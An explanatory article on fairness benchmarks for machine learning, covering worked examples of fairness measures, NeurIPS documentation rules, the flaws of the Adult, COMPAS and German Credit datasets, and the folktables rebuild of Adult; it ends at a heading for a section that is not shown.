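# Benchmark suites for fairness-aware machine learning: how datasets are chosen, released and used to compare methods

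## What a fairness benchmark is and what its builders decide

A fairness benchmark is a collection of datasets, with fixed prediction tasks, measures and code, on which researchers compare methods for making predictive models treat groups of people more equally. Most of these models sort people into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who won't, or households that earn more than a given income and those that don't. A model learns its rule from past records, and if the records favour one group, the rule usually does too. Computer scientists have published hundreds of methods for narrowing the resulting gaps; the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications. Finding out which method works best requires a common test, which a benchmark suite is meant to provide.

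A fairness-aware method changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups. A sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, defines the groups.

### The three kinds of method

A hypothetical lender has records on 1,000 past customers. In Group 1, 300 of 600 people repaid, compared with 100 of 400 in Group 2. The lender trains a model to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, then approves everyone who scores above a cut-off.

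A pre-processing method adjusts the training data. Half of Group 1 repaid but only a quarter of Group 2 did, so a model that can guess the group from a postcode learns to give Group 2 lower scores. The lender can offset this by weighting the records. In Group 1, each repayer gets a weight of 0.8 and each defaulter 1.2. In Group 2, each repayer gets 1.6 and each defaulter 0.8. Repayers then make up 40% of the weight in both groups, and the weights still add up to 1,000. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) describes other ways to balance a training set, such as changing the recorded outcomes of selected people close to the decision boundary.

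An in-training method (most papers write "in-processing") changes the learning algorithm. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. The lender can instead minimise the error plus λ times the gap between the two groups' average scores. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a large λ brings the averages closer together and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) test penalties of this type alongside adversarial methods, which train the model so that a second model cannot predict the sensitive attribute.

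A post-processing method works on the finished model's scores without changing the model. For example, the lender might approve applicants who score above 0.5 in Group 1 and above 0.4 in Group 2.

The kind of method a lender can use depends on what it controls. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains that pre-processing requires the training data, in-training methods require access to the model, and post-processing requires only the outputs. A bank that buys its credit scores from a vendor can therefore only post-process. To use separate cut-offs, the bank must know the group of every new applicant, whereas a training penalty requires that information only during training. Researchers have used in-training methods most often, in 212 of the 341 publications surveyed, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing, with some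 papers counted more than once.

Public data lets other researchers repeat a test and test competing methods on the same people's records, which they could not do if a method's inventor used a real lender's private files. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, describes benchmarks as "standardized, reusable setups that serve as shared comparison points", and attributes many disagreements in the field to differences in how researchers set up and report their evaluations.

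### Three measures, computed once

Let the lender's model now decide on 1,000 further customers with the same make-up, whose outcomes the lender knows and the model does not.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (600) | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Group 2 (400) | 60 | 40 | 30 | 270 |

The model is right about 240 + 240 + 60 + 270 = 810 people, an accuracy of 81%. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a customer who repaid, and S for the group. The three measures are:

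```
Demographic parity difference
  = | P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=2) |

Equal opportunity difference
  = | P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=2) |

Equalized odds difference
  = the larger of the equal opportunity difference and
    | P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=2) |
```

Demographic parity compares the groups' overall approval rates. The model approves 300 of 600 people in Group 1 (0.50) and 90 of 400 in Group 2 (0.225), a difference of 0.275. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who deserved approval. These true positive rates are 240/300 = 0.80 in Group 1 and 60/100 = 0.60 in Group 2, a difference of 0.20. Equalized odds also compares approval rates among people who did not deserve approval. These false positive rates are 60/300 = 0.20 in Group 1 and 30/300 = 0.10 in Group 2, a difference of 0.10. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 0.20.

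These measures can disagree. A perfect model would approve exactly the 300 repayers in Group 1 and the 100 in Group 2. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds differences would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.25, because the groups repay at different rates. Any model that approves both groups at the same rate here must be wrong about at least 100 of the 1,000 people. A lender that refuses everybody scores zero on all three measures and is still 60% accurate, because it is right about the 600 defaulters.

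Han and colleagues also use the p-rule, which is based on the ratio of the two approval rates (0.225/0.50 = 0.45 here), whereas demographic parity uses their difference.

### Why one number cannot rank two methods

Suppose the lender lowers the cut-off for Group 2 until the model approves 80 of its 100 repayers and 60 of its 300 defaulters. Both error rates now match Group 1's, so the equalized odds difference is zero. The demographic parity difference falls to 0.15 and accuracy to 80%. If the lender lowers the cut-off further, until the model approves 90 repayers and 110 defaulters, the demographic parity difference falls to zero, but accuracy drops to 76% and the equalized odds difference rises back to 0.17.

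Call this Method A, and set beside it an invented Method B that loses accuracy at a different rate:

| Demographic parity difference | Accuracy, Method A | Accuracy, Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.275 (no intervention) | 81% | 81% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 79% |
| 0 | 76% | 78% |

Method A is better for a lender who accepts a difference of 0.15, and Method B is better for one who wants none. A researcher might try to choose between them with a single score, such as accuracy minus w times the difference. With w = 0.1, A's best intervention scores 0.785 and B's scores 0.780. With w = 0.2, the scores are 0.770 and 0.780, so B ranks higher. The data can't determine w, because it depends on how much accuracy a person is willing to give up for a smaller difference, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

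The data can rule out some results. At a difference of 0.15 nobody should choose B, and at zero nobody should choose A. The remaining three results (no intervention, A at 0.15 and B at 0) form the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both accuracy and fairness. *ABCFair* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark, Fairea, that flips a model's decisions at random to meet a fairness constraint. There is little reason to use a method that loses more accuracy than random flipping does at the same difference. Many methods pass this test, though, and users still have to choose between those like A and those like B.

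### What the builder decides

Before any method runs, a benchmark's builders must choose the datasets, target, sensitive attributes, data preparation, splits, measures, base models, tuning budget, and licence and terms of release. Each choice can change which method ranks highest.

Builders often give the least thought to the choice of datasets. Many papers use Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which the field adopted by default. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) object that researchers tend to choose datasets for convenience or popularity. Builders also choose the target, which is the outcome that the model must predict. Most fairness-aware methods want a yes-or-no target, so a builder with a column of incomes has to pick a cutoff, and moving it changes the share of positives in each group.

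Builders make similar changes to sensitive attributes. A race column may hold many categories, but some methods accept only two groups, so the builder has to merge the categories, typically into the majority and everyone else. A method can then equalise results between the two merged groups while a small minority within one of them does badly. A scenario is one dataset combined with one choice of sensitive attribute or attributes, so a dataset with sex and race gives at least three scenarios, one for sex, one for race and one for both together.

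Data preparation, the cleaning, filtering and recoding done before any experiment, involves substantive choices. FairGround, the corpus and software package that Simson and colleagues built, can handle missing values by dropping the whole column, dropping the incomplete rows, or filling the gaps. If Group 2's forms are more often incomplete, dropping rows removes a larger share of that group. The package also turns categories into yes-or-no columns and, by default, keeps at most 200 distinct values per categorical or text column, grouping the rarer ones together. Simson and colleagues present these defaults as starting points that users can change, and don't claim that they are the right ones.

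A split is the random division of the data into a part for training and a part for testing, and a seed is the number that fixes the randomness so that others can reproduce the split. One split is rarely enough. If the lender keeps 30% of the 1,000 records for testing, about 30 of them are Group 2 repayers, and changing the decision on one of those people moves the group's true positive rate by more than three percentage points. Han and colleagues trained an ordinary model ten times with different splits and seeds. On German Credit, with 1,000 records, the demographic parity difference between men and women averaged 7.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a three-point improvement from a single split of that dataset is weak evidence. On Adult, with about 45,000 records, the difference averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7.

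The choice of fairness measure favours some methods over others, since a method designed to equalise approval rates will tend to score poorly on equal opportunity. The choice of accuracy measure also affects scores. If 60% of applicants would default, a lender who refuses everyone gets 60% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct decisions on repayers and defaulters.

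Pre-processing and post-processing methods also need a base model, the ordinary learning algorithm they are combined with. Simson and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If one method had a stronger base model than the others, part of its lead would come from the base model.

Tuning raises the same worry. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person fixes before training, such as λ in the lender's penalty. In a hyperparameter search, the researcher tries many settings and keeps the one that does best by a stated rule, such as the highest accuracy among settings with a demographic parity difference under 0.05. The tuning budget is the number of settings each method gets. An inventor who tries 200 settings of a new method and only one of each old method gives the new method an advantage. The search must also use data outside the test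 part, because a setting chosen on the test part may win by chance on those particular people.

Finally, builders decide how to release the datasets within the terms of their licences. A builder may not have the right to redistribute somebody else's data, so the FairGround package downloads each dataset from its original source instead of supplying copies. This respects the licence, but the benchmark then depends on the source staying online and unchanged.

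### The documents that record these decisions

Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known document, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset explain why and how they made it, who is in it and how others may use it. They answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because a question about consent, for example, is harder to act on afterwards.

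Several datasheet questions bear directly on fairness research. Microsoft asks in its template whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age or gender, how it identifies them and how they are distributed. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces the questions on consent, which cover whether people knew about the collection, whether they agreed to it and to the use of their data, the exact words they agreed to, and whether they can withdraw. FHIBE, a benchmark of photographs collected with consent, puts such questions into practice. For older datasets, the answers may be lost. Gebru and colleagues picked the datasets for the two sample datasheets in the 2018 paper largely because the original creators had documented them unusually well.

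Software cannot easily check a datasheet because it is written in prose. Croissant is a machine-readable alternative, a file that lists a dataset's name, licence, files and columns in a fixed format so that programs can load the data automatically. An extension adds what its designers call Responsible AI fields. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* links a field for limitations to work on safety and fairness, and one for personal and sensitive information to regulatory compliance. A program can confirm that an author has filled in a field, but a person still has to check whether the entry is true.

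### The NeurIPS checklist, 2021 and 2026

Journals and conferences decide whether anyone fills in such documents, and the NeurIPS rules are a good place to see how the demands have changed. The conference introduced its paper checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, wrote that they drew on datasheets among other models, and that a "no" was acceptable and no ground for rejection. The original, preserved in a copy of NeurIPS's *Checklist*, had 18 questions. The 2026 version, in the template that NeurIPS gives to authors, has 16. Three matters are especially relevant to fairness benchmarks:

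| Matter | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of hyperparameters | A question on "all the training details (e.g., data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen)" | Question 6, on "all the training and test details", with the same examples plus "type of optimizer" |
| Consent | A question on "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose data you're using/curating" | A guideline under Question 13, on new assets: "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose asset is used" |
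| Personally identifiable information | A question on whether the data contains "personally identifiable information or offensive content" | No question of its own |

The wording on hyperparameters has barely changed. In a printout of the guidelines from April 2026, NeurIPS adds that the paper or its supplement should explain how the authors chose hyperparameters. But no question covers whether the competing methods got the same tuning budget. An inventor who tried 200 settings for the new method and one for each old method could describe that procedure in full and truthfully answer "yes".

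The consent question is worded similarly in 2021 and 2026, but its scope is narrower in 2026. In 2021 it covered both existing and new data. In 2026 it is listed under new assets, where a paper that releases nothing new answers "N/A". A team that runs twenty methods on old public datasets therefore no longer has to say specifically whether the people in them consented.

NeurIPS (2023) now addresses consent and privacy mainly in its Code of Ethics, announced in April of that year. Under the Code, authors should minimise the exposure of personally identifiable information in every dataset behind a submission, public or internal, unless the individuals have given informed consent. The rule on explicit consent covers only papers that create a dataset from real people's data, and authors may instead explain why they could not ask for it. In Question 9 of the checklist, authors state whether their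 research conforms to the Code "in every respect", so a single "yes" can replace what used to be a separate answer on personal information.

Other parts have become stricter. NeurIPS now rejects papers without the checklist before review and publishes the completed checklist with the paper, whereas accepted papers could omit it in 2021. NeurIPS also asks authors to justify every answer in one or two sentences, which was optional in 2021. Authors should now state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the data split or the random starting point of training, which is an appropriate request for results on German Credit.

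### The dataset track

Papers that mainly contribute a dataset or benchmark usually go to a separate track, where the rules changed more. NeurIPS (2021) asked for documentation in a separate PDF and recommended datasheets as one format. It also required a licence, a hosting and maintenance plan, and a statement in which the authors accepted all responsibility for violations of rights. Authors could host the data anywhere and, with good reason, delay its release for up to a year after the submission deadline.

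Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, explain that the track encouraged Croissant files in 2024, when many authors found the tools burdensome, and required them from 2025, by which time the big hosting platforms could generate them. NeurIPS (2025) also required that reviewers have access to data and code at submission. In the track's review of that year, NeurIPS reported that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information and that few authors used the Responsible AI fields. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 11% had judged the work from the paper without directly inspecting the dataset.

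In 2026 the NeurIPS track became "Evaluations & Datasets", and the Responsible AI fields became compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset submission without these fields. The call for papers now requires authors to document their datasets in the machine-readable Croissant format. Authors must also submit their code with the paper if their main contribution is a "reusable executable artifact", such as a benchmark suite. Review is double-blind by default, with an exception for datasets that authors cannot anonymise; in 2021 reviewers knew the authors' names. Accepted datasets must be public by the deadline for the final version of the paper.

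The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list eight Responsible AI fields: limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, use cases, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets, and the steps of collection, preparation and labelling. NeurIPS may reject a submission that omits them. A fairness benchmark always has sensitive information to report because it needs attributes such as gender or age. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online form for these fields, authors must name each sensitive category, give the legal and ethical basis for including it, and describe any privacy measures and any remaining risk. The 2021 statement of responsibility does not appear in the 2026 call or the hosting guidelines.

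How far these requirements apply to a fairness benchmark depends on how its builder packages the data. Most fairness benchmarks reuse existing datasets. The call requires the datasets underlying a collection to meet the same standards, and the hosting guidelines require a Croissant file for each processed version of an existing dataset. But the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ limits the hosting and Croissant requirements to submissions that introduce new datasets, and asks authors who build on public data for accessible, working code and links to the sources. So a builder who publishes a cleaned copy of Adult has to document its limitations, biases and personal information, while a builder whose code downloads the original and cleans it on the user's machine may only have to share the code, even though the records describe the same people.

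## Adult, COMPAS and German Credit: three datasets used by default

Researchers test fairness-aware methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit more often than on any other datasets, though none of the three was created for this purpose. Adult's creators wanted a general test for machine learning algorithms, German Credit came out of research on computer-assisted lending, and journalists compiled the COMPAS dataset to audit one company's software.

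### Where the datasets came from

The records in Adult come from the Current Population Survey of March 1994, in which interviewers for the US Census Bureau asked people about their work, education, family and income. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted 48,842 records and donated them in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000.

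German Credit covers 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The task is to predict whether the borrower made every payment on time. Everyone in the file got a loan, so a model can learn nothing from it about applicants the bank turned down. Bad loans are much more common in the file than at the bank, because the compilers oversampled them to reach 300. The data went to the UCI repository in 1994. The cost matrix in Hofmann's *German Credit dataset* (1994) makes accepting a bad risk five times as costly as rejecting a good one.

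COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a tool that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested the tool for racial bias in 2016. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people who were assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. For most of the analysis, they counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a recidivist.

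The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had such a score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, the figures were 72% and 52%. The equalized odds difference was therefore 0.21.

Northpointe and other critics replied that a risk score should pass a different test, predictive parity, under which a "higher risk" label means the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS came close to passing: 63% of Black defendants with the label had a new arrest, and 59% of white defendants. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) links this dispute to several "impossibility results", proofs that a score generally can't satisfy both sides when the groups have different arrest rates. The reason is arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group with a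 new arrest, PPV for the share of "higher risk" labels that turn out right, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. In every group,

```
FPR = p / (1 − p)  ×  (1 − PPV) / PPV  ×  TPR
```

In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate was 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. A new score with a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a true positive rate of 0.63 in both groups would still have a false positive rate of 0.43 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

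### How often researchers use them

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted the datasets used in fairness research. They searched seven major conferences and a series of specialist workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for papers with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title, and discarded those that used the words in another sense. The remaining 558 papers used 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one paper, and nine appeared in ten or more.

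Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) made the most recent count in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They searched Scopus for work on fairness in software engineering, updated the search in September 2025, and kept 95 studies.

| Dataset | Fairness papers, 2014 to June 2021 (of 558) | Software-fairness studies, to September 2025 (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
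| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |
| Bank Marketing | 19 (3%) | 27 (28%) |

The higher percentages in the second column don't prove that reliance on these datasets has grown. Fabris and colleagues included papers on images, text and recommendation, for which Adult is unsuitable, while Nepomuceno and Petrillo covered a narrower field and combined all years. But the same three datasets rank highest in both counts, and German Credit, which has the worst documentation of the three, ranks second in the newer one.

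Fabris and colleagues think these three datasets most likely became the default because early and influential work used them. They point to a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues, a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues that brought Adult into fairness research, and ProPublica's article. Researchers with new methods then had an incentive to test them on the same data. Surveys can strengthen the effect. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 tabular datasets in detail to help researchers choose suitable data. It covers only public datasets already used in at least three fairness papers, which favours well-known datasets.

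Fabris and colleagues also wanted to know how well researchers understood the data they were using. They say the field has "documentation debt", like the technical debt programmers build up when they put speed before quality. They divide this debt into opacity, where nobody has documented a dataset properly, and sparsity, where good documentation exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. To reduce some of the debt, they wrote a short "data brief" for each of the 226 datasets, with feedback from 79 curators and other experts, and full datasheets for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

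Adult fares best of the three in this exercise, at least as a record of people. The original survey sample represented the US population, respondents described themselves, and the Census Bureau documented its variables. Still, about 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and the meaning of one column, "fnlwgt", is unclear. Fabris and colleagues also find the task contrived, since few institutions need to guess a person's income from their education and job, and the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary.

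### The sex column in German Credit

German Credit is their main example of sparsity. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on errors in its documentation, and a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), was added to the UCI Machine Learning Repository alongside the original. Its entry warns that the popular version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information".

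Some of these errors are harmless for most purposes. The original German Credit documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. A model trained on the raw codes makes the same predictions whatever the codes mean, so only people who try to interpret the model will be misled.

The error about sex matters more, because fairness researchers use that column to define the groups. The bank's data combine sex and marital status in one variable with four codes. Code 2 covers single men as well as women who are married, divorced or separated, although the original documentation said each code covered only one sex. The code table also has no clear place for widows. Researchers therefore can't determine the sex of anyone with code 2.

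Suppose, for illustration, that a model approves men 10 percentage points more often than women, but a third of the people labelled as women are men and a tenth of those labelled as men are women. If the mislabelled people are typical of their sex, the measured difference is 10 × (1 − 1/3 − 1/10), or about 5.7 points. In German Credit the mislabelled men are all single, and single men may well differ from other men in age and income, so the error could instead increase the measured difference. The same labelling errors affect the difference between men and women that Han and colleagues measured on this dataset, and repeating the runs cannot correct them.

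Many researchers missed the correction. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit, and Le Quy and colleagues also give sex as one of its two protected attributes. The error appears in software too. Version 0.9 of fairml, a package of fairness-aware methods for the R programming language, includes the dataset with a male/female "Gender" variable, according to RDocumentation's *German Credit Data*. Another R package offers credit data with the right description, in which one category reads "female-divorced and male-single", according to R Documentation's *creditdata*.

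Researchers can still use age, the other sensitive attribute that Le Quy and colleagues list. The 37 software-fairness studies that use German Credit may not all be affected, since some may compare only age groups. But any result that claims to compare men with women in this dataset is, in the words of Fabris and colleagues, "noisy at best".

### Arrests and offences in COMPAS

The target in COMPAS is more doubtful than the one in German Credit, which is at least what a lender wants to know. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, makes the most thorough case against using COMPAS as a benchmark. It starts from the fact that nobody can observe crime directly. ProPublica's file records whether the police arrested someone again. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so two people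 who commit the same offence can have different chances of arrest, and those chances can depend on race.

Using arrests as the label for reoffending can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each include 40 reoffenders, and the police arrest 20 of the reoffenders in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2. Model P flags exactly the 80 people who reoffend, and Model Q flags exactly the 50 whom the police arrest. Q is therefore more accurate than P when arrests are the label, but less accurate when reoffending is.

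| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judged by arrests | 85% | 100% |
| Equalized odds difference, judged by arrests | 0.11 | 0 |
| Accuracy, judged by offences | 100% | 85% |
| Equalized odds difference, judged by offences | 0 | 0.25 |

A benchmark with arrests as its target would rank Q first on both accuracy and fairness, even though P is right about everyone. Real data would never be this clean, but the example shows why measuring the model better doesn't help. Researchers could adjust for differences in arrest rates between groups if they knew them, but Bao and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably with criminal justice data, since there is no true record of offences to calibrate against. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* proposes the more modest step of checking how much the conclusions change under different assumed amounts of bias.

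The count of prior offences also depends on past policing. The race column is unreliable as well. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice records in which officers recorded the same people's race inconsistently, except for people they designated as Black. Someone who stays in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again, so the outcomes mainly describe people whom judges released.

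ProPublica also introduced errors when it put the data together. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had a score matched to the wrong criminal record. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the main two-year file have someone else's record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes a more serious error. The reporters' criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so they could follow people for a full two years only if COMPAS had scored them by 1 April 2014. They correctly removed later cases with no new arrest, but kept later cases with one. As a result, everyone in the file who was scored after that date is a recidivist, and the file's recidivism rate of 45% is too high. A model that has access to the date can use it to pick out these recidivists. Researchers who notice the problem have to choose their own fix, and they also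 filter the file by race in different ways, so two papers on "COMPAS" may not use the same people.

Better data would remove some of these objections, but Bao and colleagues raise another that it would not. A risk score is one step in a process that people control. Each jurisdiction decides which scores count as high, and judges can ignore the recommendation. A method that equalises error rates in the scores may therefore leave the rates at which judges jail people unchanged, or even make them less equal. Researchers who treat the data as a generic test can also lose sight of what the columns mean. Bao and colleagues report that one of them had several times reviewed manuscripts that treated "high risk" as the outcome every defendant should want, because the dataset coded it as the positive class.

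Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using COMPAS and similar datasets as generic examples for new methods. They accept some research on such data, but want people who study risk assessment to work with criminal justice specialists. They suggest well-designed simulations for those who only need to show that a method works.

### Names, consent and licences

ProPublica's COMPAS file identifies the defendants. A student's notebook, *Bachelors thesis analyses*, lists the columns of the 7,214-row version, which include full name, first name, last name and date of birth, alongside race and number of prior offences. The names and dates of birth are useless for comparing methods.

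ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through a public records request in Florida, which has strong open-records laws. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* answers "No" to the question of whether anyone notified the defendants or got their consent, and "Unknown" to the question about ethical review. It also says the dataset has not been updated since 2017. If a court sealed a defendant's record today, researchers' copies would still contain it.

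The licence is also unclear, as the datasheet reports that none was found. The general terms in ProPublica's *Data Store Archive* forbid users from republishing the raw data in full or changing it except to update or correct it, though particular datasets may have different terms. If the general terms apply, a benchmark builder who merges race categories and posts the result could be breaking them. Providing code that downloads the original is safer legally but gives every user the names.

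Adult and German Credit raise fewer difficulties. Adult's respondents agreed to take part in the survey, and the Census Bureau capped reported capital gains at $99,999 so that very rich respondents could not be identified. German Credit has no names, and South German Credit, the corrected version, has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share and adapt it with attribution. In the research catalogue entry *German Credit*, Guidotti (2019) states that the dataset contains no personal data and that consent is "not applicable". That is generous, since the file lists individual borrowers' ages, debts and marital status, although the chance of identifying anyone after fifty years must be small.

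### The case for keeping them

Shared defaults have advantages. Fabris and colleagues criticize the three datasets but credit them with recording real human processes, containing sensitive attributes, and having different rates of positive outcomes across groups, which gives fairness-aware methods a disparity to correct. Researchers who use them also can't have made up the data to suit their own method.

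These datasets are also easy to use. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, has a ready-made loader for COMPAS that selects the columns, the target and the sensitive attributes. This saves a researcher days of work, but the researcher also inherits the loader's defaults. It divides race into "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian", and its target is the two-year recidivism column in which Barenstein found the error. Convenience matters most when time is short, and Bao and colleagues observe that authors sometimes have less than a week to run extra experiments for reviewers. They add that leaving out a popular dataset is risky because reviewers may reject the paper for it. Using COMPAS can therefore be sensible for an individual author even if the field would be better off without it.

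The best argument for using the default datasets is continuity with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for example, accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, because it improves a method that Kleinberg and colleagues had demonstrated on that dataset. It describes the results as a technical comparison without reliable ground truth. This warning addresses the objection that readers might mistake the results for advice to courts, but not the possibility that biased labels could cause the wrong method to rank first.

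Continuity also requires that the old numbers be worth comparing with, and there is evidence that many aren't. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports experiments in which the researchers trained many models on the same dataset and combined their predictions. On COMPAS, individual models had "radically different" error rates for each group, but the combined predictions had a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, with accuracy as good as the best published results. On German Credit the groups became statistically indistinguishable. Most papers report a handful of individual models, so some of the unfairness that they claim to reduce may be the luck of one training run. (This doesn't contradict ProPublica, whose 21-point gap came from Northpointe's own scores, and it can't reveal bias in the arrest records themselves.)

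A researcher who wants a fair comparison therefore has to rerun the old method with the same data preparation and many splits. A researcher who can do that can also run it on a different dataset, and no longer needs COMPAS for the comparison. The old dataset is still useful for checking that the new code reproduces the original results before moving on to other data. When the old code no longer exists, researchers have only the published number, and the comparison is weakest because nobody can be sure which rows the original authors kept.

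## Folktables: prediction tasks built from United States census surveys

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) created five prediction tasks to replace Adult, using data from a much larger census survey. Their Python package, folktables, downloads the data and sets up the tasks. They also traced Adult to its exact source and showed that results on it depend heavily on the arbitrary choice of income threshold.

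### Rebuilding Adult

Adult's documentation says the records came from the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues traced them to the Current Population Survey's Annual Social and Economic Supplement, a set of extra questions that the Bureau asks once a year. They used a clue in the documentation of a related dataset that Ronny Kohavi had also helped to create.

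The 1994 file has more than 400 variables, and nobody had recorded which of them became Adult's 15 columns. For each column, the team searched for candidate variables by keyword, translated the survey's codes into Adult's, and looked for each Adult record in the partly rebuilt data. They accepted a candidate only if every Adult record had an exact counterpart on that column and all the columns already matched. Thirteen columns passed. A fourteenth, country of birth, passed once they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", though they don't know why Adult lacks those two countries. The last column, "fnlwgt", whose meaning Fabris and colleagues had found unclear, is a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample representative of the population. It doesn't exactly match any of the weights in the survey file.

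The rebuilt dataset has 49,531 records, compared with 48,842 in Adult. It probably has 689 more because Adult's creators used fnlwgt to filter the records and Ding and colleagues could not. The main advantage of the rebuilt version is that it gives each person's income in dollars, while Adult gives only whether it exceeds $50,000.

### What the $50,000 threshold does

In 1994, the median income in the United States was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A rule that predicts everyone earns less than $50,000 is therefore correct for 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

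On Adult, an ordinary logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Accuracy is higher for these two groups, which such models more often fail, because so few of their members have high incomes that predicting a low income for everyone is usually right. The model beats that trivial rule by nine percentage points overall, but by less than four in each of the two groups. Finding the few high earners is much harder. When Ding and colleagues trained another model on the rebuilt data, it recognised 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners.

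With incomes in dollars, they could also move the threshold. They tried values from $6,000 to $70,000, and at each one trained gradient boosted decision trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then applied three fairness-aware methods to equalise the rates of positive predictions:

- Learning fair representations (LFR), a pre-processing method, re-encodes the records to hide the sensitive attribute while keeping as much other information as possible.
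- Exponentiated gradient (ExpGrad), an in-training method, turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems with different weights on the records.
- Threshold adjustment, a post-processing method, sets a separate cut-off for each group.

The methods had to give up much more accuracy to reach demographic parity when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. This is probably because few people in any group earn more than $50,000, so a method can bring the groups' rates of positive predictions together by changing relatively few predictions. The relationship between fairness measures also changed with the threshold. When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference grew steadily as the threshold rose.

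High thresholds also make equal opportunity hard to measure, because it depends only on people above the threshold. If a test set contains 150 high earners from a group, a true positive rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 50 high earners, the margin is about 14, which is larger than many of the improvements researchers report.

This experiment has two weak points. Ding and colleagues chose LFR's settings at the $50,000 threshold and kept them at every other threshold, so some of its poor results elsewhere may come from tuning. The other two methods weren't tuned this way. The training and test sets also add up to only 45,849 people, about 7% fewer than the 49,531 in the rebuilt dataset. That gap is close to the share of Adult records with missing values, so the team may have dropped incomplete records without saying so. Neither problem seems large enough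 to explain the main result, which is that Adult shows the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness at only one threshold, where the loss happens to be small.

### Five new tasks

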